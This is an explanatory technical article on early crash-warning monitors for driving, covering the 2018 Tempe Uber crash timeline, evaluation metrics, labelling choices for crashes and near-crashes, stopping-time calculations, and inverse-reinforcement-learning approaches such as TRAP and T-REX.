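# Early crash warning from partial driving trajectories

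## What a crash-warning monitor sees and what it has to decide

A crash-warning monitor is a program that runs alongside a driver or an automated driving system and raises an alarm when the drive so far points towards a crash. Its inputs are camera images, radar and lidar returns (lidar measures distance with laser pulses), and the car's own speed, steering and braking. The alarm may alert a human driver or a safety operator supervising a test car, or it may trigger the brakes directly. Engineers build similar monitors for robots and other automated machines. Waiting for more evidence before raising the alarm makes a false alarm less likely but leaves less time to act, and the alarm may come too late to help.

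### One drive, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV driving itself north along Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car with an experimental driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to step in if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes the last ten seconds before the crash using the car's logs.

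Nothing was wrong for the first four of those seconds. The car sped up from 35 to 44 mph because the speed limit had risen. Then the woman started to cross the road where there was no crosswalk. This was the deviation onset, the moment when behaviour or the traffic situation first departs from normal in a way that leads to the crash. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, about 350 feet ahead, and the software classified her as a vehicle. Over the next three seconds the classification switched between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. Each change erased her tracking history, so the software kept predicting that she would stand still or travel along the neighbouring lane.

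The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds and 243 feet before impact. The NTSB judged that an attentive driver would have seen the woman at this point. That is close to what dashcam researchers call the alert time, the earliest moment at which attentive human annotators say a driver should react. The interval in Tempe was comparatively long. Moura, Zhu and Zvitia (2025), in *Nexar Dashcam Collision Prediction Dataset and Challenge*, report an average of only 1.6 seconds between alert time and event in their collection of collisions and near-collisions with cars and trucks.

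The last chance to stop the car by braking came next. Police tests found that the Volvo could slow at 0.92 g on that stretch of road (1 g is the acceleration of a falling body). From 44 mph, it would need about 21 metres to stop. It covered that distance in about 1.1 seconds without braking, so braking had to start at least that long before impact. The NTSB put the limit at about two seconds before impact because the stop itself would take 2.1 seconds, but a braking car covers only half as much ground in that time as a car at constant speed. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) calls the last chance to stop by braking *time-to-brake*, and the last chance for any manoeuvre in a chosen set, such as steering or accelerating, *time-to-react*. Braking later can still make the impact less severe, or delay the car long enough for a pedestrian to walk clear.

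At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software first predicted that the object would lie fully in the car's path. Uber's engineers had built in a one-second pause, during which the system neither braked nor alerted the operator, because they worried that false alarms would set off extreme manoeuvres. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator, who had been looking down towards her phone until about a second before the crash, took the wheel with 0.02 seconds left, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

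### Trajectory, prefix, score and lead time

The *trajectory* of such a drive is the complete time-ordered record of what the car sensed, what it did and how it moved. The *ego vehicle* is the car that carries the monitor. A trajectory's *worst-case terminus* is the severe outcome that ends it, such as a collision or leaving the road. The term comes from *Anomalous Decision Discovery using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bastola, Pesé and colleagues, 2025).

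While a warning can still help, the monitor has only a *prefix* of the trajectory, the part from its start to the present. If a whole drive gives readings x₁, x₂, …, x_T, the prefix at time t is x₁, …, x_t. From each prefix the monitor computes a *risk score* s_t, a number that is higher when the danger is greater. In the simplest design, it raises an alarm the first time s_t reaches a fixed *threshold*. If the alarm comes at time a and the crash at time y, the *lead time* is y − a. Dashcam papers call this quantity time-to-accident. *Anticipating Accidents in Dashcam Videos* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2016) uses that term and sets y = ∞ for a drive that ends safely.

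Uber's software fits this scheme well. Its score was, in effect, how hard the car would have to brake to avoid a collision, and its threshold was 7 metres per second squared, or 0.71 g. Braking that had to build up too abruptly also counted as an emergency. The lead time was 0.2 seconds. The Volvo came with its own collision-warning system, which Uber had switched off. When Volvo simulated the crash with ideal sensors and 20 variations of the woman's path, that system warned 2.5 seconds before impact, more than ten times the lead time of Uber's software.

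### Counting hits and false alarms

Engineers cannot judge a monitor from one drive, because a monitor that sounds all the time would also have warned of the Tempe crash. Suppose they run a monitor on 1,000 recorded drives, 100 of which ended in a crash, and count the drives in which it raised an alarm before any impact.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Safe drive | 90 | 810 | 900 |
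| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

*Recall* is the share of crashes for which the monitor raised an alarm (80 of 100, or 80%). *Precision* is the share of alarms followed by the crash they warned of (80 of 170, or 47%). The *false alarm rate* is the share of safe drives that set off an alarm (90 of 900, or 10%).

Raising the threshold might leave alarms in 60 of the crashes and 18 of the safe drives. Precision then rises to 77% and the false alarm rate drops to 2%, but recall falls to 60%. The remaining alarms also tend to come later, and never earlier, because the score must reach a higher value to trigger them.

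Precision depends heavily on the *base rate*, which is how often the dangerous outcome occurs. In the table it is one drive in ten. If instead one drive in 10,000 ended in a crash, and the monitor kept its 80% recall and 10% false alarm rate, then in a million drives it would catch 80 of 100 crashes and raise false alarms on 99,990 safe drives. More than 99.9% of its alarms would be false. In *When is Early Classification of Time Series Meaningful?*, Wu, Der and Keogh (2021) thought it inconceivable that anyone would use a system with that share of false alarms.

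A monitor's measured performance also depends on the unit of counting. A monitor that gives a false alarm in 1% of safe one-minute stretches will give at least one in 45% of safe hour-long drives, if the stretches are independent. Some papers use more than one unit. Wang, Li and Zhou (2026), for instance, count recall by video and precision by one-second step in *Observe Before You Alert*.

### Why an unfinished drive is harder to classify

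A complete crash trajectory includes the crash itself, so almost any classifier can learn to tell it from an ordinary drive by signs such as sudden deceleration, a jolt, or a car at rest at an odd angle. Bastola and colleagues, who trained their detector on simulated drives, call simply separating crash from no crash a trivial problem. But detecting a crash after it happens cannot warn anyone in the car. In Tempe, the Volvo's restraint system tightened the driver's seat belt 1.7 seconds after the impact, when its sensors registered that the car might be leaving the road. That signal may be useful for tightening a seat belt, but it could not have warned the driver of the impact.

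A test that includes the crash itself overstates how well a detector predicts crashes, because the detector can score by recognising the impact. Bastola and colleagues trim the final steps from every test run to prevent this, and Wang and colleagues discard every moment at or after the event. Frames from before the impact can also mislead if they come after the correct warning time. One example in *From Perception to Prediction and Intervention* (2026), a benchmark for video assistants, has a correct warning time of 18.333 seconds but includes frames from 18.8 and 20.0 seconds. Those frames show the danger more clearly, but they come too late to be evidence for a warning at 18.333 seconds.

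A prefix is hard to classify because the same beginning can have different endings. A person who walks towards the lane may stop at its edge. Two and a half seconds before the Tempe crash, the software classified the woman as a bicycle travelling along the next lane, a situation that usually ends without a crash. Wu and colleagues call this the prefix problem and illustrate it with speech: a program that responds to the first sounds of "cat" will also respond to "cattle" and "catalog". They argue that retracting the answer does not solve the problem, because the point of an early answer is to act on it. A car cannot undo hard braking in traffic. If a monitor waits until it will not need to retract its answer, it is doing ordinary classification.

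They concluded from this that early classification might never work in a real setting. Achenchabe, Bondu and colleagues (2021) rejected that conclusion within months in *Early Classification of Time Series is Meaningful*. It looks too strong, at least for driving. In the last seconds before an impact, speed and distance rule out most of the harmless outcomes, and ordinary cars such as the Volvo already have collision warnings as standard. The prefix problem gets worse the earlier the alarm is meant to come.

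Nor does an early alarm have to be certain. Renault, Bondu and colleagues (2024), in *Early Classification of Time Series*, write the loss from deciding at time t as a sum of two costs:

loss = C_m(ŷ | y) + C_d(t)

Here C_m is the cost of answering ŷ when the truth is y, and C_d is the cost of having waited until t. The best time to decide minimizes their sum, but finding it exactly would require the whole series, so a monitor has to estimate it from the prefix. Studies usually assign the same cost to every kind of error and assume that the cost of delay grows linearly. Neither assumption suits a crash, because a missed collision is far worse than a needless alarm, and the cost of delay stays low for a while and then rises sharply at the last chance to brake.

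Wu and colleagues' second objection, which has held up better, is that information from the future can slip into a test unnoticed. Many standard datasets rescale each recording to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, which requires the complete recording. One such dataset tracks the hand of an actor who either draws a gun or points a finger. In 2009, Xing, Pei and Yu reported in *Early Prediction on Time Series* 86.7% accuracy on this dataset after reading, on average, the first 47% of each movement. When Wu and colleagues shifted each test recording up or down by a small random amount, about what a camera tilt of 1.9 degrees would produce, accuracy fell to 68.7%. The accuracy of five other methods and variants also fell, from 86.7–95.3% to 58.7–71.3%. Renault and colleagues cite a count in which 71% of the field's reference datasets have this rescaling built in.

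### The score and the alarm rule

A monitor has to estimate how dangerous the situation is and decide whether to sound the alarm now. In Tempe, both steps failed separately. The danger score stayed low for more than four seconds after the radar first detected the woman, because the software kept losing track of her movement and did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The alarm rule then delayed the warning by another second. A better alarm rule could not have made up for the late score, because even without the delay, the warning would have come only 1.2 seconds before impact. A full stop required 1.1 seconds, which left a human operator no time to react.

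Renault and colleagues call a design *separable* when one component makes the prediction and another, trained independently, decides when to act on it. In an *end-to-end* design, a single system learns both. *Early Classification of Time Series in Non-Stationary Cost Regimes* (2026) reports that separable designs dominate the literature and that their standard baseline is to act as soon as the predicted probability passes a threshold. Separation lets engineers make the alarm stricter without retraining the predictor, and lets researchers compare alarm rules on the same scores, but errors in the score carry over directly to the alarm. Renault and colleagues leave open which design performs better.

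The alarm rule can be more complex than a threshold. Wang and colleagues train a danger estimator on dashcam video, freeze it, and then train a second component that chooses among staying silent, observing and alerting. When the system observes, it withholds the warning and changes which frames it samples next.

### Three ways to learn a score

A risk score can be a probability or some other quantity. In *VAGNet* (2026), a dashcam model, the score reflects the probability of a later accident, while in Uber's software it was a braking force. The meaning of a learned score depends on the examples used to train the model.

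Some monitors learn only from whether a whole drive ended in a crash. Cutting the drive short at random points produces many prefixes, each with the same label as the full drive. These labels are easy to collect because a simulator records every crash automatically, but they are imprecise. A prefix from a drive that crashed is labeled "crash" even if it ends well before anything went wrong.

Other monitors learn only from normal operation. In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco and Calzana (2019) trained a neural network to reconstruct camera images from ordinary simulated driving. The network reconstructs unfamiliar scenes poorly, so the size of the error serves as the risk score. This approach needs no crash data, but the score measures unfamiliarity, so it can be high even when a scene is safe.

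The remaining approach trains on labels that mark, for each moment, whether a collision follows within a few seconds. Wang and colleagues set this span, called the *prediction window*, to five seconds. These labels are the closest to what a driver wants to know, but they take the most work to produce. Annotators went through hundreds of thousands of videos to build the Nexar collection of Moura and colleagues, which holds 750 collisions and near-collisions. The predecessor of the model in *Beyond the Beep* (2026) learned from 40,000 dashcam clips to predict collisions involving the ego vehicle.

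Crash warning is a form of early classification of time series, a problem Xing and colleagues formulated in 2009 with hospitals in mind, where newborns with sepsis had shown abnormal heartbeat patterns 24 hours before their diagnosis. Chan and colleagues applied the idea to driving in 2016, using a network that reads video frames one at a time and a set of 620 dashcam clips that end in an accident and 1,130 that do not. In 2019 Stocco and Calzana studied failures of self-driving software in a simulator rather than traffic accidents. In 2025 Bastola and colleagues trained on cut trajectories, with the worst-case terminus as the only label.

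## Choosing the outcome to warn about and the time by which a warning must come

Before training a monitor, designers have to decide which events it should warn about and how late a warning can come and still help. Research groups have made these decisions differently, so an alarm that counts as a success in one test can count as a false alarm in another.

### Crashes rather than anomalies

Bastola and colleagues label how a drive ends rather than whether the driving is abnormal. Many crashes begin with abnormal driving, but it takes too many forms to list, and most of them do no harm. In their simulator, a drive reaches a worst-case terminus only if the car drives off the road or hits something, such as a traffic cone, a wall or another vehicle.

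Their evaluation shows how awkward the alternative is. To find out whether the detector also picked up odd behaviour, they wrote rules with cut-offs for zigzagging, sudden braking, sudden turns, frequent lane changes and tailgating. They set the zigzagging cut-off by eye and took the one for sudden turns, a sideways acceleration of 0.8 m/s², from research on discomfort. Taken at face value, that cut-off is very low, since a car following a bend of 50-metre radius at 23 km/h reaches it.

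An anomaly detector can flag real surprises that pose no danger. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a self-driving car that expects its neighbour to stay in lane. The prediction is equally wrong whether the neighbour turns into the self-driving car's path or away from it, so the detector would flag both turns, even though turning away leaves the road ahead clearer than before and only turning in is dangerous.

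Outside a simulator, researchers have to identify crashes from recordings. For *VZCrash*, Bianconcini, Piñeiro Monteagudo and colleagues (2026) collected motion-sensor recordings from 73,010 commercial vehicles in the United States. They define a crash as any unintentional contact, regardless of fault, or any accidental departure from the road. Potholes, trailer couplings and deliberate off-road driving can produce jolts similar to those of a crash, so trained reviewers also watched the dashcam video, and three of them had to agree on a label.

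Severe endings are also very rare. In 48 hours, a fleet of about 123,000 vehicles produced 735,000 recordings of harsh driving, among which reviewers confirmed 143 crashes. They checked only the 1,000 recordings that their models scored highest, so the true number may be larger. To find 108 of those crashes, a simple rule based on peak acceleration produced 780 false positives, while a neural network trained on the full collection produced 10. Detecting a crash after impact is easier than warning of one beforehand, but even here the simple rule would have filled the crash class with potholes and hard stops.

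The larger problem with labelling by outcome is that the label depends on luck. If a car drifts over the centre line, the drive is labelled safe when the road is empty and a crash when a lorry is coming the other way, although the two prefixes may be identical until the lorry appears. With unlimited data this would matter little, because the score would converge to the fraction of such drifts that end in a crash. With only a few hundred crashes, the monitor learns mostly from chance differences in timing.

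### Whether a near-collision counts

One remedy is to count near-crashes as positive examples too. The best evidence for this comes from the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, which recorded ordinary drivers with cameras and motion sensors. In *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*, Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010) used its data to examine whether near-crashes can stand in for crashes. They define a near-crash as a situation in which somebody has to brake, steer or accelerate close to the vehicle's limits to avoid an impact.

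| Driver reacted | Crashes | Near-crashes |
|---|---|---|
| All conflicts | 45 of 68 (66%) | 723 of 760 (95%) |
| Conflicts with the vehicle ahead | 5 of 14 (36%) | 377 of 377 (100%) |

Guo and colleagues concluded that for a large share of events, the lack of a reaction determined whether a conflict became a crash. They found no contributing factor that occurred only in crashes. Conflicts that end in a crash and those that don't therefore look much alike until the last second or two, and a driver in either could have benefited from a warning.

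Leaving out near-crashes also inflates the count of false alarms. *Estimating Crash Risk Using Naturalistic Driving Study Data* (Guo, 2010), a talk on the same study, reports 69 crashes and 761 near-crashes. A monitor that raised an alarm before each of these 830 events and at no other time would have a precision of 8% if only crashes count, and 100% if near-crashes count as well. The problem gets worse once a monitor is in use, because a warning that works turns a crash into a near-crash, and a crash-only label then counts that warning as a false alarm.

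Whether near-collisions count as positives varies with the system's purpose. Moura and colleagues count them as positives in the Nexar collection, and so does *BADAS* (Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues, 2025), which describes a collision-prediction model from the same dashcam company. Bianconcini and colleagues label near-misses as negatives, which makes sense for a system that has to recognise an impact after it happens. For the later model in *Beyond the Beep*, annotators labelled hard braking separately so that a driver who merely brakes hard is not treated as an example of a collision. The training set contains 34,900 hard-braking events and 24,100 positives.

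The objection to near-collisions is that they are hard to measure consistently. They involve no impact or damage, and *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity* notes that observers vary greatly in their judgements of severity. Counts also vary between studies. The 100-Car study found 11 near-crashes for every crash. *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database* reports fewer than two per crash in a much larger American study, where a search of 5.5 million trip files found 2,705 near-crashes and 1,549 crashes. Differences in search rules and definitions are a likelier explanation for this gap than a change in traffic.

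When Guo and colleagues pooled crashes with near-crashes, every risk factor they examined looked less dangerous than it did from crashes alone, although the estimates became more precise. A monitor trained on pooled labels could learn the same bias and underrate whatever turns a near-crash into a crash, such as a driver who is not looking. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026) used raters' severity grades for 2,000 SHRP 2 near-crashes and found that near-crashes were useful for modelling events of moderate and high severity, but that extreme crashes still needed better substitutes.

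Whether a substitute for crashes is valid depends on its purpose, as *From Lagging to Leading* (2026) points out about hard braking as a sign of crash risk. A warning monitor is meant to reach a driver or a braking system while the outcome can still change, so a severe near-collision is a proper positive example. Near-misses have already proved useful for an algorithm that drives a car rather than issuing warnings. University of Michigan's *Self-driving cars* (2026) reports a 90% improvement in safety performance after researchers made better use of near-misses and outright failures in the algorithm's simulation data.

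### Whose crash counts

Many early dashcam datasets include any accident the camera filmed, so a monitor trained on them learns to raise an alarm when two other cars collide on the far side of a junction. Goldshmidt and colleagues reviewed three of these datasets, DAD (Chan and colleagues, 2016), DADA-2000 and DoTA, to check whether each accident involved the ego vehicle.

| Dataset | Ego vehicle involved | Not involved | Share not involved |
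|---|---|---|---|
| DAD | 13 | 150 | 92.0% |
| DoTA | 327 | 255 | 43.8% |
| DADA-2000 | 75 | 51 | 40.5% |
| Nexar | 672 | 0 | 0% |

These figures cover only part of the older collections. DAD, for example, has 620 accident clips, of which Goldshmidt and colleagues reviewed 165 and dropped two because the collision came within two seconds of the start. But *VAGNet* also reports that most DAD accidents do not involve the car with the camera. Its experiments use all 938 available DADA accidents that do involve that car, which is roughly half of the 1,962 clips Moura and colleagues list for that collection.

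The 13 relevant accidents in DAD are too few to support a strong conclusion about warning a driver. A model can score well on the original labels by recognising an accident anywhere in the frame, but in a real car, most warnings about distant accidents would be false alarms. Some distant accidents do matter, because a wreck may block the lane ahead and put the ego vehicle on course for a collision. A label based on what happens to the ego vehicle will capture these cases if the car hits the wreck or narrowly avoids it.

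More recent work has mostly adopted this restriction. *Accident Anticipation via Temporal Occurrence Prediction* (2025) keeps only ego-involved accidents from the large MM-AU collection. The Nexar collection is more restrictive. Its positive clips, 400 collisions and 350 near-collisions, all involve a car or truck and a real or potential impact at the front of the ego vehicle. Moura and colleagues left out incidents with pedestrians, bicycles, motorcycles, animals and stationary objects. The other 750 clips show normal driving. The clips last about 40 seconds on average. The dashcam saved each one because it sensed hard braking or sudden acceleration, so even the safe drives tend to contain an abrupt movement, which makes them harder and more useful negative examples than quiet cruising.

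The narrow definition of a positive would have excluded a pedestrian crash like the one in Tempe from the collection. Goldshmidt and colleagues found that their model, when trained only on these clips, caught a notably smaller share of events with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists than of events with vehicles. The share it caught of events with animals was much smaller still.

### When danger begins

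Although a crash has a fairly exact time, the danger leading up to it has no exact start. The label still needs a start time, because every alarm before it counts as premature and every alarm after it counts as a hit. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) describes the same difficulty in research on drivers' reactions, where real traffic conflicts often lack a clear moment from which to measure reaction time.

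Dataset builders have defined the start of danger in several ways. For DADA-2000, it is when the other vehicle first appears in the picture. This is easy to agree on but usually too early, since a car can be visible for a long time before it does anything wrong. DAD uses the onset of abnormal behaviour. For DoTA, annotators mark the moment when the accident seems inevitable to them. Moura and colleagues call that judgement subjective. Also, if a crash really is inevitable, a warning can only make it less severe. Moura and colleagues instead use the alert time, which depends on when a driver should react.

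The definitions can give very different times. In Tempe, an alarm 4.5 seconds before impact would have come after the radar first detected the woman but before an attentive driver could have seen her. It would count as a success under the definition based on first appearance, but as a false alarm under those based on alert time or inevitability.

Such cases affect published results. *Accident Anticipation via Temporal Occurrence Prediction* treats the video before the frame where an annotator saw the anomaly appear as safe driving, and computes the false alarm rate from that part. An alarm a tenth of a second before the marked frame therefore counts as an error, while one at the frame itself counts as an early success. *Progressive Risk Estimation for Accident Anticipation* (2026) had no such marks for the Nexar test clips, so it placed the onset exactly 2.0 seconds before every accident.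 A fixed onset is consistent, but it ignores the difference between a slow merge and a car that shoots out of a side street.

Moura and colleagues tried to reduce the subjectivity by having ten annotators mark each positive clip. They used the median answer for the event time and the second-latest answer for the alert time, so nine of the ten annotators had called for action by then. They chose this strict alert rule to shorten the interval between alert and event and to increase agreement, while preventing one late annotator from setting the label alone. The interval averages 1.6 seconds and never exceeds 4.5 seconds. In a considerable share of clips, it lasts only a few frames, too short for any human driver to respond. *From Perception to Prediction and Intervention* uses the warning time annotated on Nexar videos as the moment when a video assistant should give its single warning per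 video.

Goldshmidt and colleagues had ten annotators certified in defensive driving mark the moment when they would begin to take defensive action, and used the median answer as the label. Over 726 collisions involving the ego vehicle, the median alert came 1.70 seconds before impact and the mean 1.81 seconds, with 90% between 0.70 and 3.47 seconds. The researchers suspect that alerts more than 3.47 seconds before impact were responses to ordinary traffic.

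Calling these figures human reaction times is misleading, because a reaction time runs from a signal to a response, whereas these intervals run from a judgement to an impact. The Nexar annotators, unlike a driver on an ordinary trip, also knew that something was about to go wrong, because they had to mark the event as well as the alert. The intervals are therefore probably somewhat longer than they would be for such a driver.

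### The latest useful warning

Human alert times show when people recognise danger. They do not show whether that is early enough. For a stationary obstacle straight ahead, the answer follows from the speed v, the braking deceleration a and the delay d between the alarm and the start of braking. During the delay the car covers a distance of vd. It then needs v²/(2a) to stop. Dividing the total by v gives the shortest lead time that still allows a full stop, measured as the time the car would take to reach the obstacle without braking:

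minimum lead time = d + v/(2a)

At 15 m/s (54 km/h) and with firm braking of 7 m/s², the second term is 1.07 seconds. A car that brakes automatically 0.2 seconds after the alarm therefore needs about 1.3 seconds of warning, and a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs about 2.6 seconds. A reaction time of 1.5 seconds is a reasonable round figure, since a simulated driver behind another vehicle took 1.4 seconds to begin slowing down in one example from *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025).

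| Speed | Braking starts after 0.2 s | Braking starts after 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 0.9 s | 2.2 s |
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 1.3 s | 2.6 s |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 1.6 s | 2.9 s |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 2.3 s | 3.6 s |

If a warning comes at the median human alert time, 1.7 seconds ahead, and the car is travelling at 15 m/s, the obstacle is 25.5 metres away. The driver covers 22.5 metres before touching the brake, which leaves 3 metres, so the car hits at √(15² − 2 × 7 × 3), or about 13.5 m/s. Braking has removed a tenth of the speed and under a fifth of the energy. With automatic braking, the same warning stops the car more than 6 metres short of the obstacle.

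A monitor that raises the alarm exactly when attentive humans would is therefore early enough to trigger automatic braking at town speeds, but too late for a driver who has to come to a full stop. More than half of the 726 annotated events left less time than the 2.6 seconds in this example. To help a driver, the monitor would often have to raise the alarm before trained observers see any reason for one, when the prefix holds the least evidence. At 30 m/s, even automatic braking needs more than the median alert time.

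This simplified calculation assumes a dry road and full braking force from the first instant. It ignores steering, which can sometimes still avoid an obstacle when braking cannot. In *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior*, the simulated driver typically steered and braked together in such cases. The numbers also change if the obstacle is moving, and many of the annotated collisions involved other moving vehicles. The comparison with the 726 events therefore gives a sense of scale, not a count of crashes that a warning could have prevented.

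### Inevitable collision states and time-to-collision

Robotics researchers have a formal version of this deadline. An *inevitable collision state* is a state from which the machine will hit something whatever it does next. *Inevitable collision states*, the paper that introduced the concept, includes moving obstacles as well as fixed ones. The textbook section *The region of inevitable collision* defines the set of all such states as

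X_ric = { x(0) : for every possible sequence of actions, x(t) ∈ X_obs at some t > 0 }

where x(t) is the machine's state at time t and X_obs is the set of states in which it is touching an obstacle. Its example is a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h, two metres from a large wall. At very low speeds the region is barely larger than the obstacle, but its depth grows with the square of the speed, as the stopping distance does. In the example of the car at 15 m/s, which can only brake, the region begins 16 metres before the obstacle. A useful warning has to come earlier than that boundary by at least the reaction delay.

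The definition is exact but rarely usable in a car. When the car can steer, the region takes complicated shapes, and according to the textbook section, there is no practical way to determine accurately whether a state lies inside it. Moving traffic makes this harder. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) notes that a complete check would have to account for the car and everyone around it over an infinite span of time.

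The car must also assume something about what other drivers will do. Farid and colleagues object that most methods assume the worst and therefore predict inevitable collisions nearly everywhere. On a two-lane road, any oncoming car could swerve across the line too late for anyone to avoid it. A monitor that treated this possibility as certain would warn about every oncoming car, while one that ignored it would miss the rare driver who does swerve.

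Researchers have relaxed the requirement in different ways. *Inevitable Collision States: a Probabilistic Perspective* replaces the worst case with estimates of where obstacles may go, so that a state can be more or less likely to end in a collision. *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments* guarantees only that the robot will be at rest if a collision occurs. That guarantee is sensible for a slow robot in a corridor, but less so for a car on a motorway, where a stationary car is itself a hazard.

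Driver-assistance engineers often use a much simpler quantity, *time-to-collision*, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* works with its inverse,

1/TTC = max(0, v_ego − v_other) / Δx

where Δx is the gap. The inverse has the practical advantage of being zero, rather than infinite, when the cars are not getting closer.

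For a stationary obstacle, time-to-collision is the lead time in the stopping calculation, so the car at 15 m/s with a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds needs an alarm at 2.6 seconds. If the vehicle ahead is travelling at a steady 10 m/s, the driver has to slow by only 5 m/s, and an alarm at 1.9 seconds is early enough. A fixed time-to-collision threshold is therefore stricter in some situations than in others.

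Time-to-collision errs in the opposite direction from worst-case reasoning because it assumes that everyone will keep their present speed. Suppose one car follows another at 15 m/s with a gap of 7.5 metres. The closing speed is zero, so the formula shows no danger. Then the leading car brakes at 7 m/s². Half a second later, time-to-collision is still 1.9 seconds, but the cars will collide in less than one second, before a driver with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds has touched the brake. To warn in time, a monitor would have to treat the short gap itself as a risk and issue the warning while both cars were still travelling at the same speed.

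## Learning from crash outcomes: cut trajectories and learned rewards

A driving simulator automatically records whether a run ended in a crash, but not when the run began to go wrong. In July 2025, Bastola and colleagues proposed a way to train an early detector using only the outcomes as labels. Their method, TRAP (Trajectory-Reward Guided Adaptive Pretraining), first uses inverse reinforcement learning to learn a numerical measure of good driving. It then cuts the recorded crash runs short at random points and trains a classifier to predict from these shortened runs which ones will crash. Two other researchers had already used inverse reinforcement learning to find unusual journeys in GPS records.

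### Inferring what a driver wants

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually finds a *policy* (a rule for choosing actions) that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from recorded behaviour and looks for a reward function under which that behaviour would have been a good choice. Oh and Iyengar (2019) applied this to anomaly detection in *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, to their knowledge for the first time. Their detector flags a new journey if it earns little reward under the reward function inferred for that person, because the person then had no apparent reason to make it.

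Their model assumes that people choose a journey τ with probability

p(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

where R(τ) is the sum of the rewards along the journey and Z makes all the probabilities add up to one. A journey whose total is one point higher is therefore about 2.7 times as likely. Z runs over every possible journey, which is far too many to list, so Oh and Iyengar train a policy alongside the reward function to generate a sample of them. The two take turns. The reward network raises the rewards along real journeys and lowers them along generated ones, and the policy then adapts to collect more of the new reward.

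The reward network has ten outputs, each trained on a different random resample of the journeys. Their average r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. The detector turns it into a normality score,

n(s, a) = (r(s, a) − m) / σ

where m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the reward over all observations. It flags scores of −2 or lower. A more cautious version also requires the ten outputs to agree roughly with one another. In one example, the score dropped while a person took a detour and recovered on the way back, so it can locate the unusual stretch within a journey.

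In one test, Oh and Iyengar learned the habits of ten people from their GPS tracks and mixed in journeys made by others. When anomalies made up 10% of the test data, the detector found 85% of them with a precision of 31%. The best competing method, a recurrent network trained to reconstruct ordinary sequences, found 72% with a precision of 20%. Requiring the detector's outputs to agree raised its precision to 35% and lowered its recall by one percentage point. Without that requirement, precision fell from 31% to 16% when anomalies made up 5% of the test data instead of 10%.

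The other test is closer to crash warning. It used taxi trips from Porto, Portugal, and counted any trip of more than 50 minutes as an anomaly. A detector could have spotted those trips from their length, so Oh and Iyengar cropped them from the end until they were about as long as the others. The detector then had to recognise a long trip from its beginning. Oh and Iyengar's method found 57% of the long trips with a precision of 92%, while the recurrent network found 56% with a precision of 87%. Their *F1 scores*, which combine precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), were 0.70 and 0.68. Inferring the drivers' preferences had helped a good deal in recognising other people's journeys, but it added little in predicting how a trip would end from how it began.

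Bastola and colleagues object that training a policy alongside the reward is slow and unstable, and that someone has to tune the cut-off for every new application. They also object to the assumption that the recorded driver is close to optimal. If an expert driver habitually follows too closely, a reward function fitted to that driver will reward tailgating.

### A reward learned from worsened driving

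TRAP avoids the last assumption by learning from comparisons. It adds varying amounts of noise to an expert driving policy, records the resulting runs (*rollouts*), and ranks them by noise level, with the noisiest runs ranked worst. A neural network is then trained to assign a reward to each state so that better-ranked runs have higher totals. The expert can be imperfect as long as it drives better than its noisy versions.

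The training formula comes from a method called T-REX, which Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, developed to help robots and game-playing programs outperform their demonstrators. If run j ranks above run i, the formula gives the probability that the reward function puts them in the right order:

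P(i below j) = exp(Σⱼ r̂(s)) / [exp(Σᵢ r̂(s)) + exp(Σⱼ r̂(s))]

Here r̂(s) is the learned reward of state s, and each sum runs over the states of one run. Training minimizes −log P over many pairs. Suppose a mildly disturbed run has a total reward of 4 and a heavily disturbed one has a total of 2. The formula then gives P = 0.88 and a loss of 0.13. If the totals were swapped, P would be 0.12 and the loss 2.1, and training would shift reward towards the states in the milder run.

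The idea of ranking runs by injected noise comes from a successor method, D-REX, which Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) describe in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*. They trained a policy to copy a demonstrator, then replaced a growing share of its actions with random ones. They assumed that the copy was better than random behaviour and that more noise would make it worse. On two simulated robots and seven Atari games, average performance did fall almost steadily as they added noise.

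The ranking preserves the order of the noise levels but not the distances between them. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, proved that with three runs, the loss places the middle run's total reward halfway between the other two. If those two have 0% and 100% noise, the middle run gets the same total whether its noise is 1% or 50%. On ten simulated tasks, they found that performance followed an S-shaped curve as noise increased. The rewards they learned by fitting that curve had a correlation of about 0.95 with the true ones, compared with about 0.75 for earlier work.

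Driving may well have a steep curve of this kind. A small steering error leaves the car in its lane, but a slightly larger one puts it off the road. A reward learned from ranks alone would then overstate the danger of mild noise. More recent work also questions the order itself. *Imitating the Imperfect* remarks that performance may not decline steadily with noise in complex settings, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) gives a counterexample, with one state and three actions, to the reward estimate that T-REX and D-REX share. Bastola and colleagues do not report how their expert's driving changed with the noise.

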